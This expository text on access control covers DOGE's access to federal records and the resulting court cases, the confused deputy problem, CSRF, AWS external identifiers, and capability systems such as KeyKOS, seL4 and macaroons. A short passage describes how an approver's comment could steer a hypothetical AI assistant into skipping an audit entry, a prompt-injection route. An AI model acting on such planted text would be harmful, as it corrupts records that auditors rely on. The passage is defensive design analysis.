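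The inspector general attributed the write access to human error and found that the bureau had followed its procedures for 19 of 20 users. GAO examined only Elez's access and found that the bureau had fully implemented 5 of 14 controls. Both findings can be true because Elez came in by an unusual route. Bureau staff must sign the computer security rules to get a laptop, so officials who saw that he had a laptop assumed he had signed. He hadn't, because he worked for the Treasury and had not gone through the bureau's usual induction. The bureau allowed 60 days for security training, but he left after 16 days without taking it. The bureau and the Treasury both thought the Treasury should hold his exit interview, but nobody held one.

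Judges also set access rules. On 6 February Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly allowed only Krause and Elez from the DOGE team to have access to payment records, according to Fortune (2025). Her order described Elez as a special government employee, a kind of temporary adviser, and gave him "read only" access as his duties required. The newsletter Notes on the Crises, in *Afternoon of Day Seven of the Trump-Musk Treasury Payments Crisis of 2025* (2025), pointed out that a government lawyer could argue that the limit did not cover source code, because records are data. Good Morning America reported that, according to Gioeli, Elez could edit only isolated copies of the code and could not publish changes to the live systems. The order seems to have got Elez's status wrong, since GAO lists him under a different type of temporary appointment.

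From 8 February a New York court barred DOGE staff from the payment systems altogether, and on 11 April it allowed access under conditions. GAO made six recommendations in April 2026, including checking that the access administrators grant matches what was approved. The bureau agreed with that recommendation and two others. In July the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter to the Treasury that drew on both audits. GAO is still examining access after 11 April 2025.

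The check GAO recommends is easy to automate. The system should raise an alarm whenever a user has a permission that nobody approved for them. This works only if the ticket makes clear which permissions were approved, and the ticket in this case didn't.

### An access rule in a statute

The Privacy Act of 1974 generally bars a federal agency from disclosing a person's record without consent, but it has exceptions. One of them, 5 U.S.C. § 552a(b)(1), covers disclosure inside the agency. The agency that keeps a record may show it to its own officers and employees if they "have a need for the record in the performance of their duties". Written like the hospital's rule for charts, this becomes:

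```
may_see(u, r) =
    u.employer = r.agency
    and u.duties ≠ none
    and u needs r to perform u.duties
```

Access requires the right employer, role and purpose. If the Act applied to the grants office, Ruiz could read application 417 because she works there, decides applications, and has to decide this one. She could not read her neighbour's application out of curiosity, even though she would meet the first two conditions.

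A computer can check her employer against the personnel file and can roughly check her duties against her role, but it can't reliably check whether she needs a record. The office could add a field called "needs this record", but the field would only contain some official's opinion.

The official who makes an appointment can also influence all three conditions. She can hire a person, choose his duties, and describe them so broadly that he seems to need access to everything. If the job is to modernise the grants office's software, it isn't obvious whether he needs all 1,000 real applications or could work with invented ones. The lawsuits over DOGE were largely about this kind of disagreement.

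### Social Security

The Social Security Administration (SSA) oversees benefits for nearly 72 million people and holds bank, tax and medical records. When DOGE staff asked for sweeping access to records with names attached, career officials resisted and then resigned. A new acting head took over and granted the access. This account comes mainly from the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, in Heytens, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*.

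The change happened among the people who could instruct the access system, so nobody had to break into anything. The resignations at least made the dispute visible. If the grants office's AI agent handled access requests and accepted any instruction from the current director, a new acting director could make the same change without a standoff or resignations.

The government argued that the eleven members of the team were SSA employees. It said the agency had taken them on, given them the same privacy and ethics training as other staff, and allowed them the access that dozens of colleagues already had. It also said the team was carrying out the president's directive to modernise agencies' technology while looking for fraud and waste. On appeal, the government mainly argued that the plaintiffs (two unions and an association of retired people) did not object to other SSA employees seeing their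 members' data, so the team could not harm them by seeing it.

The challengers replied that the team's members were not ordinary SSA employees, since five were special government employees and six were on loan from other agencies. They also said that SSA had never shown why the team needed records that identified people. Judge Robert King, who sided with them, noted that SSA's own staff had long done the same kind of work under stricter limits. He read the agency's evidence as suggesting at most that anonymised data might slow the team down. Bloomberg Government's *Split 4th Cir. Upholds DOGE Social Security Access Restrictions* reported that he had earlier written that the team had more access than all but a few of SSA's most trusted employees. This is compatible with the government's figure of dozens, since both describe a small group in a large agency.

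### How the courts divided

In April 2025, Judge Ellen Hollander, who heard the Social Security case in Maryland, issued an injunction that let trained and vetted DOGE staff use anonymised data, and specific identifiable records where they needed them. This was close to the Privacy Act's rule, with a judge enforcing the requirement of need. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction. It said the usual factors favoured the government but did not explain how. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, the dissent argued that the government had not shown that waiting would cause irreparable harm.

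Fifteen judges of the Fourth Circuit then reviewed the injunction, and in April 2026 nine of them held that the plaintiffs could sue. Judge Toby Heytens compared the team to a janitor who reads a patient's private journal after the psychiatrist in the same office hands it to him. It matters which of them reads the journal, even though they have the same employer.

Nine judges, a partly different group, cancelled the injunction. Six of them thought the Supreme Court's order had settled the matter. Heytens and two others reasoned that the harm was not irreparable, because a court could award damages or order the team to destroy its copies if the plaintiffs eventually won. The other six judges would have kept the injunction. The court did not decide whether the team had needed the records.

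In a related case in March 2025, Judge Deborah Boardman blocked DOGE's access to information at the Treasury, the Department of Education and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps federal workers' personnel records. She found that the government had not adequately explained why DOGE needed the information (Fortune, 2025). In August an appeals panel overturned her order by two votes to one. Judge Julius Richardson called the case "exceedingly similar" to the one in which the Supreme Court had sided with the government (Education Week, 2025).

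Richardson also argued from probability that a case that looks strong on every point may still be unlikely to succeed. If a plaintiff has to win five independent points and has a 75% chance on each, her overall chance is 0.75^5, or about 24%. The full court later rejected this approach, reasoning that judges can't assign such numbers reliably and that legal points are often not independent. It still declined to rehear the three-agency case (Harrison 2026, *4th Circ. Won't Rehear Spat Over DOGE's Agency Data Access*).

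In October 2026, Judge Denise Cote ruled on need itself in a separate case, holding that OPM had broken the Privacy Act. She found that it had given 20 people administrator-level permissions without showing a legitimate need, requiring the usual privacy training or following least privilege, according to SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026). She also held that a modernisation project does not by itself justify access to confidential records, which directly contradicts the idea that an official can create a need by assigning a broad task. She wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the access, Fortune reported (Rogelberg, 2026).

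The courts disagreed less about the meaning of the rule than their rulings suggest. Boardman, Hollander and Cote each examined the claimed need and found it unproven or inadequately explained. The judges who ruled for the government relied mainly on other grounds, such as whether the plaintiffs had suffered an injury or could wait for a final judgment. Some of them also doubted the Privacy Act claims. The Supreme Court hasn't ruled on the question of need.

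### What the logs could show

Some technical controls worked. The Treasury bureau's laptops blocked unauthorised software, and one blocked access to a USB device that Elez connected. Connecting the device did not in itself break a rule, and GAO could not establish what it was for. GAO also used the logs to help date the mistaken write access and confirm that Elez changed no data with it.

The controls did much less to restrict information that passed from person to person. Krause had no account on the payment systems, but his "over the shoulder" access let him ask bureau staff to open any of them and show him particular data. The system checked the staff member's permission, and no log linked the lookup to Krause, so the bureau can't list what he saw.

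The bureau's email filter also left a gap because it mainly looked for personal data going outside the government. On 30 January 2025 it let Elez send two DOGE staff at another agency a file with the names of more than 350 people and the amounts the US Agency for International Development had paid them. He put the file's password in the same email and hadn't obtained the required approval. Staff found the email only when they examined his laptop after he left. They judged the privacy risk low because the file contained no Social Security numbers or addresses.

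At SSA, even the judge was misinformed about who had access. In January 2026 the government corrected sworn statements it had made to Hollander. According to King's dissent, SSA admitted that it had left the team's access in place for four days after Hollander ordered it to stop, and that one member had searched for personal information on the last morning. It had also given members access to other records when her orders forbade it. Democracy Forward's *Motion for Discovery* (2026) recounts that the agency had assured her its safeguards kept its data off private servers. In fact, team members had shared data through an outside company's server, and SSA could not determine exactly what they had shared or whether it was still there. SSA also disclosed that a team member had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political advocacy group, though it had seen no evidence that any data reached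 the group.

Charles Borges, SSA's former chief data officer, made a more serious allegation in August 2025, that DOGE staff had apparently authorised themselves to copy the agency's master file of Social Security numbers to a cloud server outside its oversight. If so, the same people requested and approved the access. The government's lawyer said there was no evidence that anyone had compromised the data, and Judge Harvie Wilkinson warned his colleagues that the report was still unsubstantiated.

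The plaintiffs may now be able to test some of this, because Hollander ordered discovery in April 2026, which lets them demand documents and testimony. The government argued in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the agency no longer had a DOGE team. Hollander denied the motion on 26 June.

A similar disagreement remains at OPM. The agency has since tightened its procedures, and the government argues that the court doesn't need to do anything more, according to The Dispute Index's *OPM's DOGE data access broke the Privacy Act, judge rules* (2026). The plaintiffs want the court to order the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff still have, according to Federal News Network's *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (2026). An administrator can remove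 someone from a role in seconds, but that doesn't delete files the person has already copied. Cote's ruling came 21 months after the president created the DOGE Service.

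## The Tymshare compiler and the confused deputy

A program can misuse authority even if nobody has stolen its credentials and its administrators gave it only the permissions they intended. The standard example comes from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Around 1977, a user got a program to overwrite the company's billing records, which the user could not have changed directly. Hardy told the story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) and called it nearly true, with inessential details changed.

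### The lost billing file

The program was a compiler, which translates programmers' code into a form the computer can run. It was stored in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran it could name a file where it would write debugging output.

1. Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the programming language people used. It wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
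2. To make that possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.
3. The company also kept its billing information in SYSX, in a file called BILL.
4. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and debugging output replaced the billing information.

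Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, and he doesn't blame the code that wrote the debugging output. That code was correct until the engineers added the licence. To notice the danger, they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file.

### Repairs that did not work

The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to any file in SYSX, but the name SYSX did not exist when programmers wrote that code, and someone with legitimate access might want output there. A ban on BILL alone would have left the directory's other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have had to update the compiler for each new one.

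Changing the operating system's rule for opening files was no easier. Each clause that allowed a new kind of access made some secure program insecure, and each restriction broke a program that worked. When Hardy last wrote the rule down, it contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

Tymshare then added a command that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use. The compiler could switch to the user's authority before opening the debugging file, and the operating system would refuse to open BILL. This solved the compiler's problem, but some of Tymshare's other programs needed more than two authorities, and programs also had kinds of authority that didn't involve files. The changes spread through the system, and Hardy saw no obvious way to generalise them.

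### Two sources of authority

Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources" and had no way to keep them apart. Let U be the set of files the user may write to and L the set covered by the licence. The operating system let the compiler write to a file f if

f ∈ U ∪ L.

Permission to write the statistics should have depended on L alone, and permission to write the debugging output on U alone. BILL was in L but not in U, so the combined test accepted it. The programmers knew which authority each piece of code should rely on, but they could not specify it in a request to open a file. Novak has the same problem when he activates two roles in one session.

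This is ambient authority, which a program can use just by running under some identity. Waterken's *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, a page from a web server project, explains that the environment automatically adds all possibly relevant authority to every request. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) credits Mark Miller and Dean Tribble with the term.

Alan Karp, who works on the safety of AI agents, defined a confused deputy in a mailing-list discussion, Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026), as one that "uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." He complained that people keep proposing least privilege as the cure, although it solves different problems. His complaint is slightly too strong, because a licence for STAT alone would have saved the billing file. But the compiler needs to write to STAT, so a user could still have named STAT as the output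 file and wiped out the statistics. Hardy warned readers looking for another solution to remember that STAT needs protecting too.

### One token for the name and the permission

The Tymshare compiler received the name of the file to write to separately from its permission to write there. Hardy's solution was to combine the two in a capability, which both identifies a file and grants access to it.

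When the operators install the compiler, they give it a token for STAT. A user who wants debugging output passes the compiler a token for the output file instead of a name. The compiler writes statistics with the operators' token and debugging output with the user's. Only users with legitimate access to BILL have a token for it, so only they can have the compiler write there. The compiler doesn't have to examine any names or know what else the user may open. Karp thinks this last point matters because in many situations, such as handling health records, learning a requester's permissions may itself break a policy or a law.

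Hardy reported that adding capabilities to a system's traditional mechanisms sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. He wanted capabilities to be the foundation, as in KeyKOS, the operating system he worked on next.

### A browser that works for every page

When Novak logs in to the grants office's payment site, the site gives his browser a cookie, a piece of text that identifies his session. Browsers have traditionally sent a site's cookie with every request to that site, whichever page prompted the request.

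Suppose Novak then opens a page on another website that contains a hidden form, addressed to the payment site and filled in to approve order 417. His browser submits the form with the cookie, so the payment site receives what looks like Novak's approval. Engineers call this cross-site request forgery. The browser acts both for Novak and for every page it displays, and the cookie doesn't show whether Novak or a page initiated the request.

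One defence is to put an unguessable secret in the payment site's forms and reject any request without it. The other website doesn't know the secret, so it can't write a form that works. Waterken describes this as a move from ambient to explicit authority, because the request must now carry something that authorises it.

Another defence is to label each request with where it came from. According to MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, browsers can add a line to each request showing whether it came from the same site, another site or directly from the user. Willison (2026), in *CSRF Protection Demo*, showed that a server can now use these labels to reject forged requests without a secret.

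Clickjacking gets past both defences. The attacker loads the real payment page, makes it transparent and lays it over a game. Novak tries to click on the game but presses the real "approve" button. The request comes from the payment site's own page, with the right secret and a truthful label. To stop this, the site has to control who can load the page, for example by giving it an unguessable address, as Waterken suggests.

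### A vendor with many customers

Cloud roles have the same weakness when a company acts for several customers. AWS's *The confused deputy problem* uses the example of a firm that monitors its customers' cloud spending. Suppose the grants office hires it:

1. The office creates a role that can read its spending data. The trust policy names the firm's AWS account, and the office gives the firm the role's full name.
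2. Somebody else becomes a customer of the firm and enters the grants office's role as his own. Role names aren't secret, and he may have guessed it.
3. He asks the firm for a report. The firm's software asks to assume the role, and AWS agrees because the trust policy names the firm.
4. The firm shows him the grants office's data.

AWS's remedy is the external identifier, a value that the firm assigns to each customer and sends whenever it assumes a role on that customer's behalf. The grants office writes its own value, say 12345, into the role's trust policy. If x is the value the firm sends and x_r is the value in the policy of role r, a caller c now receives a credential only if

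c ∈ T(r) and x = x_r.

| Who asks the firm for a report on the grants office | Identifier the firm sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The grants office | 12345 | permit |
| Another customer, whose identifier is 67890 | 67890 | refuse |
| Another customer, if the firm lets him type in an identifier | 12345 | permit |

The check depends on the firm attaching the right value, so AWS insists that the firm, not the customer, generate it. AWS also advises firms to test each new role with and without the correct identifier, and not to keep a role that works without it. The identifier is optional. NCC Group's *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019) describes it as probably necessary for a program that assumes roles for more than one outside party, and probably unnecessary for one that uses only roles from a trusted list.

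Amazon's own services can also become confused deputies. An office that lets Amazon's logging service write to one of its storage folders may receive logs from a stranger's account, because the folder's policy checks which service is writing but not who configured it. AWS recommends that the policy also check a label identifying the account the service is acting for.

### How vendors applied the identifier

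In June 2020 the security-testing company Praetorian published *AWS IAM Assume Role Vulnerabilities Found in Many Top Vendors*, a survey of 90 vendors that used such roles. Of these, 37% had not implemented the identifier correctly. Some suggested the same value to everyone or let customers choose their own, often so that a large company could use one value across dozens of accounts. Another 15% showed the customer a value that looked fixed, but their servers accepted a different one if the customer altered the request. In total, 52% of the vendors, or about 47, had one of these flaws. Most of the 90 sold cloud security services, and outside testers had examined many of them for years.

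The danger depended on what each vendor's role could do. Some roles could read only billing information, while others could change a customer's systems. Some vendors blocked the attack by refusing to register an AWS account that another customer had already registered. This defense fails if the first customer leaves the vendor and forgets to delete the role.

Praetorian wanted vendors to guard the identifier like a private key, whereas AWS says it is not a secret. An attacker gains nothing by knowing another customer's identifier if the vendor's server always sends the one it assigned to the customer making the request. But if customers can choose the identifier, secrecy is the main protection left.

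Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) examined the customers' side, using data from thousands of organisations. It found that 2% of the roles customers had created for outside vendors didn't require an identifier, and that 10% gave the vendor dangerously broad access. The 2% is consistent with Praetorian's 52%, because a role can require the identifier while the vendor lets an attacker supply it.

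### The approver's assistant

Suppose the grants office gives its payment approvers an AI assistant, separate from the agent that drafts decisions. Every night, as a standing duty to the office, the assistant compares applications with payment orders and records possible duplicate payments in a register for the auditors. During the day it answers questions from Novak and the other approvers.

The assistant's office permits it to read all applications and payment orders and to write to the register. Novak's own permissions include reading payment orders but not applications. If the system pools the two sets of permissions, the assistant can use any of them whoever is asking. The alternative is to label each request with the authority it relies on, so that the system checks the nightly work against the office's permissions and Novak's questions against Novak's own.

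| What happens | Should it work? | Pooled authority | Labelled requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nightly check reads application 417 | yes | permit | permit |
| Novak asks to see payment order 417 | yes | permit | permit |
| Novak asks to see application 417 | no | permit | refuse |
| Novak leaves, and asks for order 417 the next day | no | permit | refuse |
| Novak's comment makes the nightly check skip order 417 | no | permit | permit |

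In the fourth row, N is empty because Novak no longer holds the post, but O is unchanged because the assistant still has its duty to the office. If the system pools N and O, a former approver who can still reach the assistant can use the office's authority through it. This problem differs from privilege creep because it can happen even if an administrator removed all of Novak's permissions on time.

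### Whether labels are enough

Labels correct the third and fourth rows only if Novak can't choose the labels. The office's software should set the label from the session in which the request arrived, not from anything Novak types. The vendors that accepted altered identifiers failed to do this.

The label also has to survive when one program calls another. If the assistant passes Novak's question to a search service, and the search service queries the database, the database may receive only the search service's identity. *ACLs Don't* (Close, 2009) argues that access lists can't produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information gets lost as messages pass between them. The search service and every program after it would have to pass on Novak's label.

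The last row is harder. Suppose Novak can attach a comment when he approves an order, and he writes on order 417 that he has already ruled out a duplicate. That night the assistant reads the comment and leaves the order out of the register. Every label was correct, because the assistant read the order and wrote the register with the office's authority, as it should. But Novak has changed a record he has no permission to edit.

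Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, studied this kind of influence in a small formal programming language. Let F(c, r) be the final content of a protected record r after the deputy and an attacker's program c have both run. Let G(c, r) be its final content if c runs alone, with only the attacker's permissions. The deputy is safe if, for every c and r, at least one of these conditions holds:

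1. F(c, r) = F(c′, r) for every other program c′, so the attacker has no effect on the record.
2. F(c, r) = G(c″, r) for some program c″, so the attacker could have produced the same content without the deputy.

Novak's comment fails both tests. The register would have been different without it, and he couldn't have edited the register himself.

Capabilities fail here too. Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities block attacks like the one on BILL, in which the attacker chooses the target. They don't stop an attacker from influencing what the deputy writes to a target it already has. Capabilities prevent every attack in the model if trusted code never has access to the records at risk, but Rajani and colleagues call that restriction useless for almost all practical purposes. Here, it would stop the assistant from writing to the register at all.

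Their alternative is to label the data as well as the requests. Each value carries a mark for the least trusted party that affected it, and the system refuses to write a value with Novak's mark to the register. One version needs less computation because it tracks only copied data, so it would miss a comment that merely makes the assistant skip an entry. The full version also tracks how data affects which steps a program takes, and it prevents every attack in the model.

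Even the full version needs exceptions. A user of the Tymshare compiler could legitimately affect his own bill by submitting a longer program, and the auditors may want the assistant to act on a comment that corrects a misspelt name. Rajani and colleagues let a designer mark particular steps as endorsed, which exempts them from the check. Somebody at the grants office would have to decide which comments may affect the register. Tracking is also very coarse for a language model, because any text it reads may affect anything it writes, which makes prompt injection possible. Once the assistant had read one comment from Novak, everything it wrote for the rest of that session would have to carry his mark.

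The office could instead run two assistants, so that neither draws authority from two sources. One would do the nightly check with the office's permissions and never see approvers' comments. The other would answer Novak with only his permissions. The first assistant couldn't read an honest explanation for an apparent duplicate, so the auditors would get more false alarms and would have to ask Novak about those payments themselves.

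## KeyKOS and its successors: authority carried by capabilities

Hardy helped Tymshare build KeyKOS, an operating system based on capabilities alone, which went into production in January 1983. According to *The KeyKOS Nanokernel Architecture* (Bomberger, Frantz and colleagues), Tymshare needed more accurate billing than any system then offered, round-the-clock service, and a way for customers who distrusted each other to share one machine.

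The idea is older than KeyKOS. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* traces it to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who proposed in 1966 that the core of an operating system should keep, for each running computation, a list of the objects it may use and what it may do with each. The computation refers to an object by its position in the list, so it has no way to refer to an object that isn't listed.

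### What makes a capability unforgeable

Most operating systems identify a file by its name, a string anyone can type. A KeyKOS program instead has 16 numbered slots that hold capabilities. It can ask the kernel, the small core that controls the machine, to send a message through slot 5, but only the kernel can read the bits stored there. The kernel also keeps capabilities and ordinary data in separate kinds of storage, so a program can't write a number into memory and then use it as a capability.

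Some programming languages offer similar protection. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) explains that C++ lets a programmer turn any integer into a memory reference, so references can be forged. Java doesn't allow this.

### Three ways to obtain one

A program can get a capability only by creating an object, by being created with the capability, or by receiving it from another program. The system supplies the first capabilities, such as those for its disks. Let H be the set of pairs (x, y) such that x holds a capability for y.

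1. Creation: if x creates a new object n, H gains (x, n).
2. Endowment: x can start n off with a capability for y, so H gains (n, y), only if (x, y) ∈ H.
3. Transfer: x can give z a capability for y, so H gains (z, y), only if (x, z) ∈ H and (x, y) ∈ H.

If Ruiz's program wants to let Novak's program read application 417, it needs a capability for the application and another for Novak's program.

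If we draw a line between x and y for every pair in H, none of these rules can join two groups of points that start out unconnected. Miller and Shapiro's phrase for this is "only connectivity begets connectivity". Creation adds a new point to x's group, endowment links that point to something already in the group, and transfer links two points that were both already linked to x.

### Are the two methods equivalent?

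*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues that access lists and capabilities are not equivalent, even though they are the columns and rows of one access matrix, because the matrix shows a single moment and leaves out the rules for changing it. The paper calls the common assumption that they are equivalent the Equivalence Myth, and describes three differences between them.

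The first is how a program refers to things. With lists, the name of a file and the permission to use it reach the system separately, which is how the Tymshare compiler came to overwrite the billing file. Unix has both styles. The command `cp foo.txt bar.txt` gives `cp` two names, so it needs the authority to open any file the user might name. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command interpreter opens the two files and passes them to `cat`, which needs no other authority.

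The second is who can hold authority. An access list has to name its subjects, so they are usually accounts that change slowly. A capability system can treat every running copy of a program as a separate subject. As in some designs for AI agents, the grants office could start a new copy of its agent for each application, with capabilities for that application only. Misleading text in application 417 then couldn't make the agent access application 418.

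Third, each holder of a capability decides whether to pass it on, whereas with access lists, whoever controls an object decides who may use it.

The first difference is the strongest, because Miller, Yee and Shapiro show that no list system can combine the name with the authority. They claim the other two differences only for systems in practice. The matrix allows a list to name individual running programs, but they knew of no system that did so.

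They also argue that people use "capability" for several different things. One is the copyable key that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. An object capability works differently:

| | Access-control lists | Capabilities as copyable keys | Object capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does naming an object always bring the authority to use it? | no | no | yes |
| Must a program choose which authority to use? | no | yes | yes |
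| Can the protected object be a program with capabilities of its own? | not specified | no | yes |
| Must the giver already have access to the recipient? | not specified | no | yes |

Critics have said that capability systems can't stop authority from spreading and can't take it back. Miller, Yee and Shapiro accept both claims for copyable keys but deny them for object capabilities.

### Can a capability system confine a program?

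Engineers use the word "confinement" for what Saltzer and Schroeder wanted for borrowed software, running it where it can't pass on what it reads. In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a system relying only on capabilities couldn't guarantee this. Suppose the grants office has a confidential program that may read the public folder but must not write to it:

1. A public program has a capability to write to the public folder. It stores a copy of that capability in the folder.
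2. The confidential program reads the folder and picks up the copy.
3. It uses the copy to write confidential data into the folder.

Others repeated the argument for two decades. Miller, Yee and Shapiro reply that the first step works only if a program can store a capability wherever it can store data, which KeyKOS and most other capability systems prevent. In such systems, the office can let the two programs exchange data but not capabilities. Paul Karger's 1988 thesis, which they quote, attributed a "fundamental inability" to capability systems but acknowledged eight pages later that KeyKOS achieved confinement. According to Miller and Shapiro, Boebert later called his paper "no more than an offhand remark".

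KeyKOS lets a customer check a supplier's program before running it, as Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues explain in *Security in KeyKOS*. Suppose a supplier sells the office a program that looks for fraudulent applications. The supplier packages it as a factory, an object that produces working copies without revealing the code. The office has its own factory inspect the supplier's factory and list the capabilities that each copy would start with. If one of them leads back to the supplier, such as a capability to storage the supplier owns, the program fails the check. Otherwise each copy starts with only what the office gives it, and under the transfer rule it can't gain a route to the supplier unless something it can reach provides one.

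This kind of confinement restricts messages but not every signal. Rajunas and colleagues acknowledged that one program might learn something about another by timing how long a shared page of memory took to load, although they expected other activity on the machine to obscure the signal.

Gutmann (2015), a security researcher, dismissed the whole defence in a mailing-list post also headed *Capability Myths Demolished*. He wrote that anyone can demolish myths by choosing examples carefully and proposing solutions that don't have to work in practice. His post of a few lines gives no example of a capability system that failed. KeyKOS ran commercial services for years, which is enough to refute any claim that capability systems can't work. But his doubt about whether such solutions work in practice has some support, since every mainstream operating system still relies on access lists.

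### seL4

The best-known successor of KeyKOS is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code developed by a research group in Australia. In 2009 the group completed a machine-checked proof that the code meets its specification. Heiser, one of its creators, reports in *seL4* (2026) that the kernel runs in electric cars from the Chinese company NIO, in an aircraft communication system, and in national security systems. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people to break into a drone protected by seL4, and nobody succeeded.

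The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* announced in 2026 that the proofs have been extended to cover confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors, which means that one program can't learn another's data without authorisation. A recent release fixed security problems in parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of these problems.

The proofs show that seL4 enforces whatever distribution of capabilities its users choose, but they can't show that the distribution is sensible. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system or network services and takes rare expertise to use well. His group's newer system, LionsOS, is easier to use because it fixes the parts and their permitted connections at build time. That suits a car, whose parts rarely change, but people often join and leave an office, so an office needs a way to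 take capabilities back.

### Taking access back through a forwarder

In 2001 Ajay Chander, Drew Dean and John Mitchell wrote that in systems of unforgeable references "revocation is infeasible". David Redell had published a method in 1974. Suppose Ruiz wants Tan to see her draft of decision 417 until Friday:

1. Ruiz's program creates two linked objects, a forwarder and a switch. The switch holds a capability for the draft.
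2. She gives Tan a capability for the forwarder and keeps the switch.
3. When Tan sends the forwarder a request, it goes through the switch to the draft, and the answer comes back. Tan can use the forwarder as if it were the draft.
4. Tan passes a copy of his capability to Novak.
5. On Friday Ruiz tells the switch to stop, and it drops its capability for the draft. The forwarder no longer works for either Tan or Novak.

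In outline, the code is short:

```
make_forwarder(target):
    forwarder: on any message, if target ≠ none, pass it to target
    switch:    on "revoke", set target = none
    return forwarder, switch
```

Miller, Yee and Shapiro concede that "capabilities themselves are not literally revocable". Tan still has his capability for the forwarder, and nobody can take it from him, but he can no longer use it to reach the draft. Miller and Shapiro think critics overlooked this kind of revocation because they counted only permissions (direct access) and not authority (everything a program can bring about through other programs). Tan never had permission to use the draft, so by the critics' count there was nothing to revoke.

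Kernels can also revoke capabilities directly. In seL4, the owner of a capability can invalidate it at any time, which cancels any capabilities the owner has delegated from it.

### Handing over the director's post

Forwarders let the grants office separate the director's authority from Hall. Suppose the job requires 40 capabilities. A program called the registry holds all 40 for the office and never gives them to anyone directly.

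1. When the office appoints Hall, the registry creates 40 forwarders that share one switch, and gives them to her.
2. Hall opens application 417 by sending a request to one of the forwarders.
3. When she leaves, the registry turns off the switch, and all 40 stop working together.
4. The registry creates 40 new forwarders with a new switch and gives them to her successor, Meyer.

With roles, an administrator could add Meyer and forget to remove Hall. With capabilities, the office can write the registry so that appointing a director always turns off the old switch first. Each new director needs new forwarders, because Hall could keep copies of any she passed to Meyer, and both would then have working access.

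This also settles which permissions in Hall's row of the access matrix belong to the post, because the registry issued those capabilities under the director's switch. She received access to her own pay records separately and keeps it after the handover.

That knowledge is in the registry, not in the capabilities. A capability works for whoever holds it. If Hall lends one to her cousin while she is director, the application receives the same request from him as it would from her. The registry accepts appointments from whoever holds the capability to appoint directors, so if Hall still holds it after she leaves, she can reappoint herself.

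### What Hall keeps

Whether a copy survives the handover depends on the route by which it reaches the object.

| What Hall did as director | After the handover |
|---|---|
| Gave Tan a copy of her forwarder for application 417 | Tan's copy stops |
| Wrapped a forwarder in one of her own and gave that to Novak | Novak's access stops |
| Asked the archive for a file and received a direct capability for it | She can still open the file |
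| Created a report with her own program | She still controls the report |
| Copied the text of application 417 | She still has the text |

The first two stop because every request still passes through the director's switch. This can also stop legitimate work. If Hall had properly asked Tan to look into application 417, his work would stop when she left, although most decisions of an office outlast the person who made them. The registry should therefore give Tan directly any access that is meant to continue after Hall leaves, with a separate switch.

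The third gap is the most serious. A simple forwarder passes on any reply, including one that contains a capability. Rajunas and colleagues warned that if two parties can exchange capabilities, nobody can be sure of cutting the connection between them. The remedy is a forwarder that checks traffic in both directions and replaces every capability it sees with another forwarder controlled by the same switch. Rajunas and colleagues thought this monitoring was enough in some cases.

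Hall keeps control of the report because the creator of an object gets full access to it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn saw the same problem in discretionary control, because the person who creates a file isn't always its owner. If the registry creates documents on the director's behalf, the office holds the original capability and Hall gets a forwarder. The office can then end her access by disabling the forwarder, but she keeps any text she has already read or copied.

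### Conditions that travel with a token

A forwarder can also limit authority, for example by passing on requests to read and refusing requests to write, or by expiring on a certain date. But every request has to go through it, which is awkward when Hall, the archive and the payment system are on different companies' computers. Those computers have no shared kernel to protect capabilities, so the token has to be a string of characters that nobody can guess.

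Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons*, a 2014 paper mostly from Google, designed such a token that anyone can narrow and nobody can widen. It uses a standard function, HMAC(k, m), which computes a short code from a secret key k and a message m. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work backwards from the code to the key. Suppose the archive has a secret key K and issues a token with the identifier "id", and its holders then add two conditions:

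s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "application is between 400 and 450")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation is read")

The token contains the identifier, the two conditions and only the last code, s₂. Tan can add "before 1 September" by computing HMAC(s₂, "before 1 September") and pass the new token to Novak without contacting the archive. Novak can't remove that condition, because he would need s₂, which Tan didn't send him. Adding "application is between 1 and 1,000" wouldn't help him either, because a request has to meet every condition. The archive knows K, so it can recompute the chain, compare its last code with the one in the token, and check the conditions against the request.

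Such a token is a copyable key like those Saltzer and Schroeder described. Hall can email it to anyone, and there is no switch between the holder and the archive that could cut off access. Birgisson and colleagues list four ways to end its authority. The issuer can make the token expire within seconds, require recent proof of some fact, have the archive check a list of cancelled tokens, or split the authority among several tokens that the user must collect afresh.

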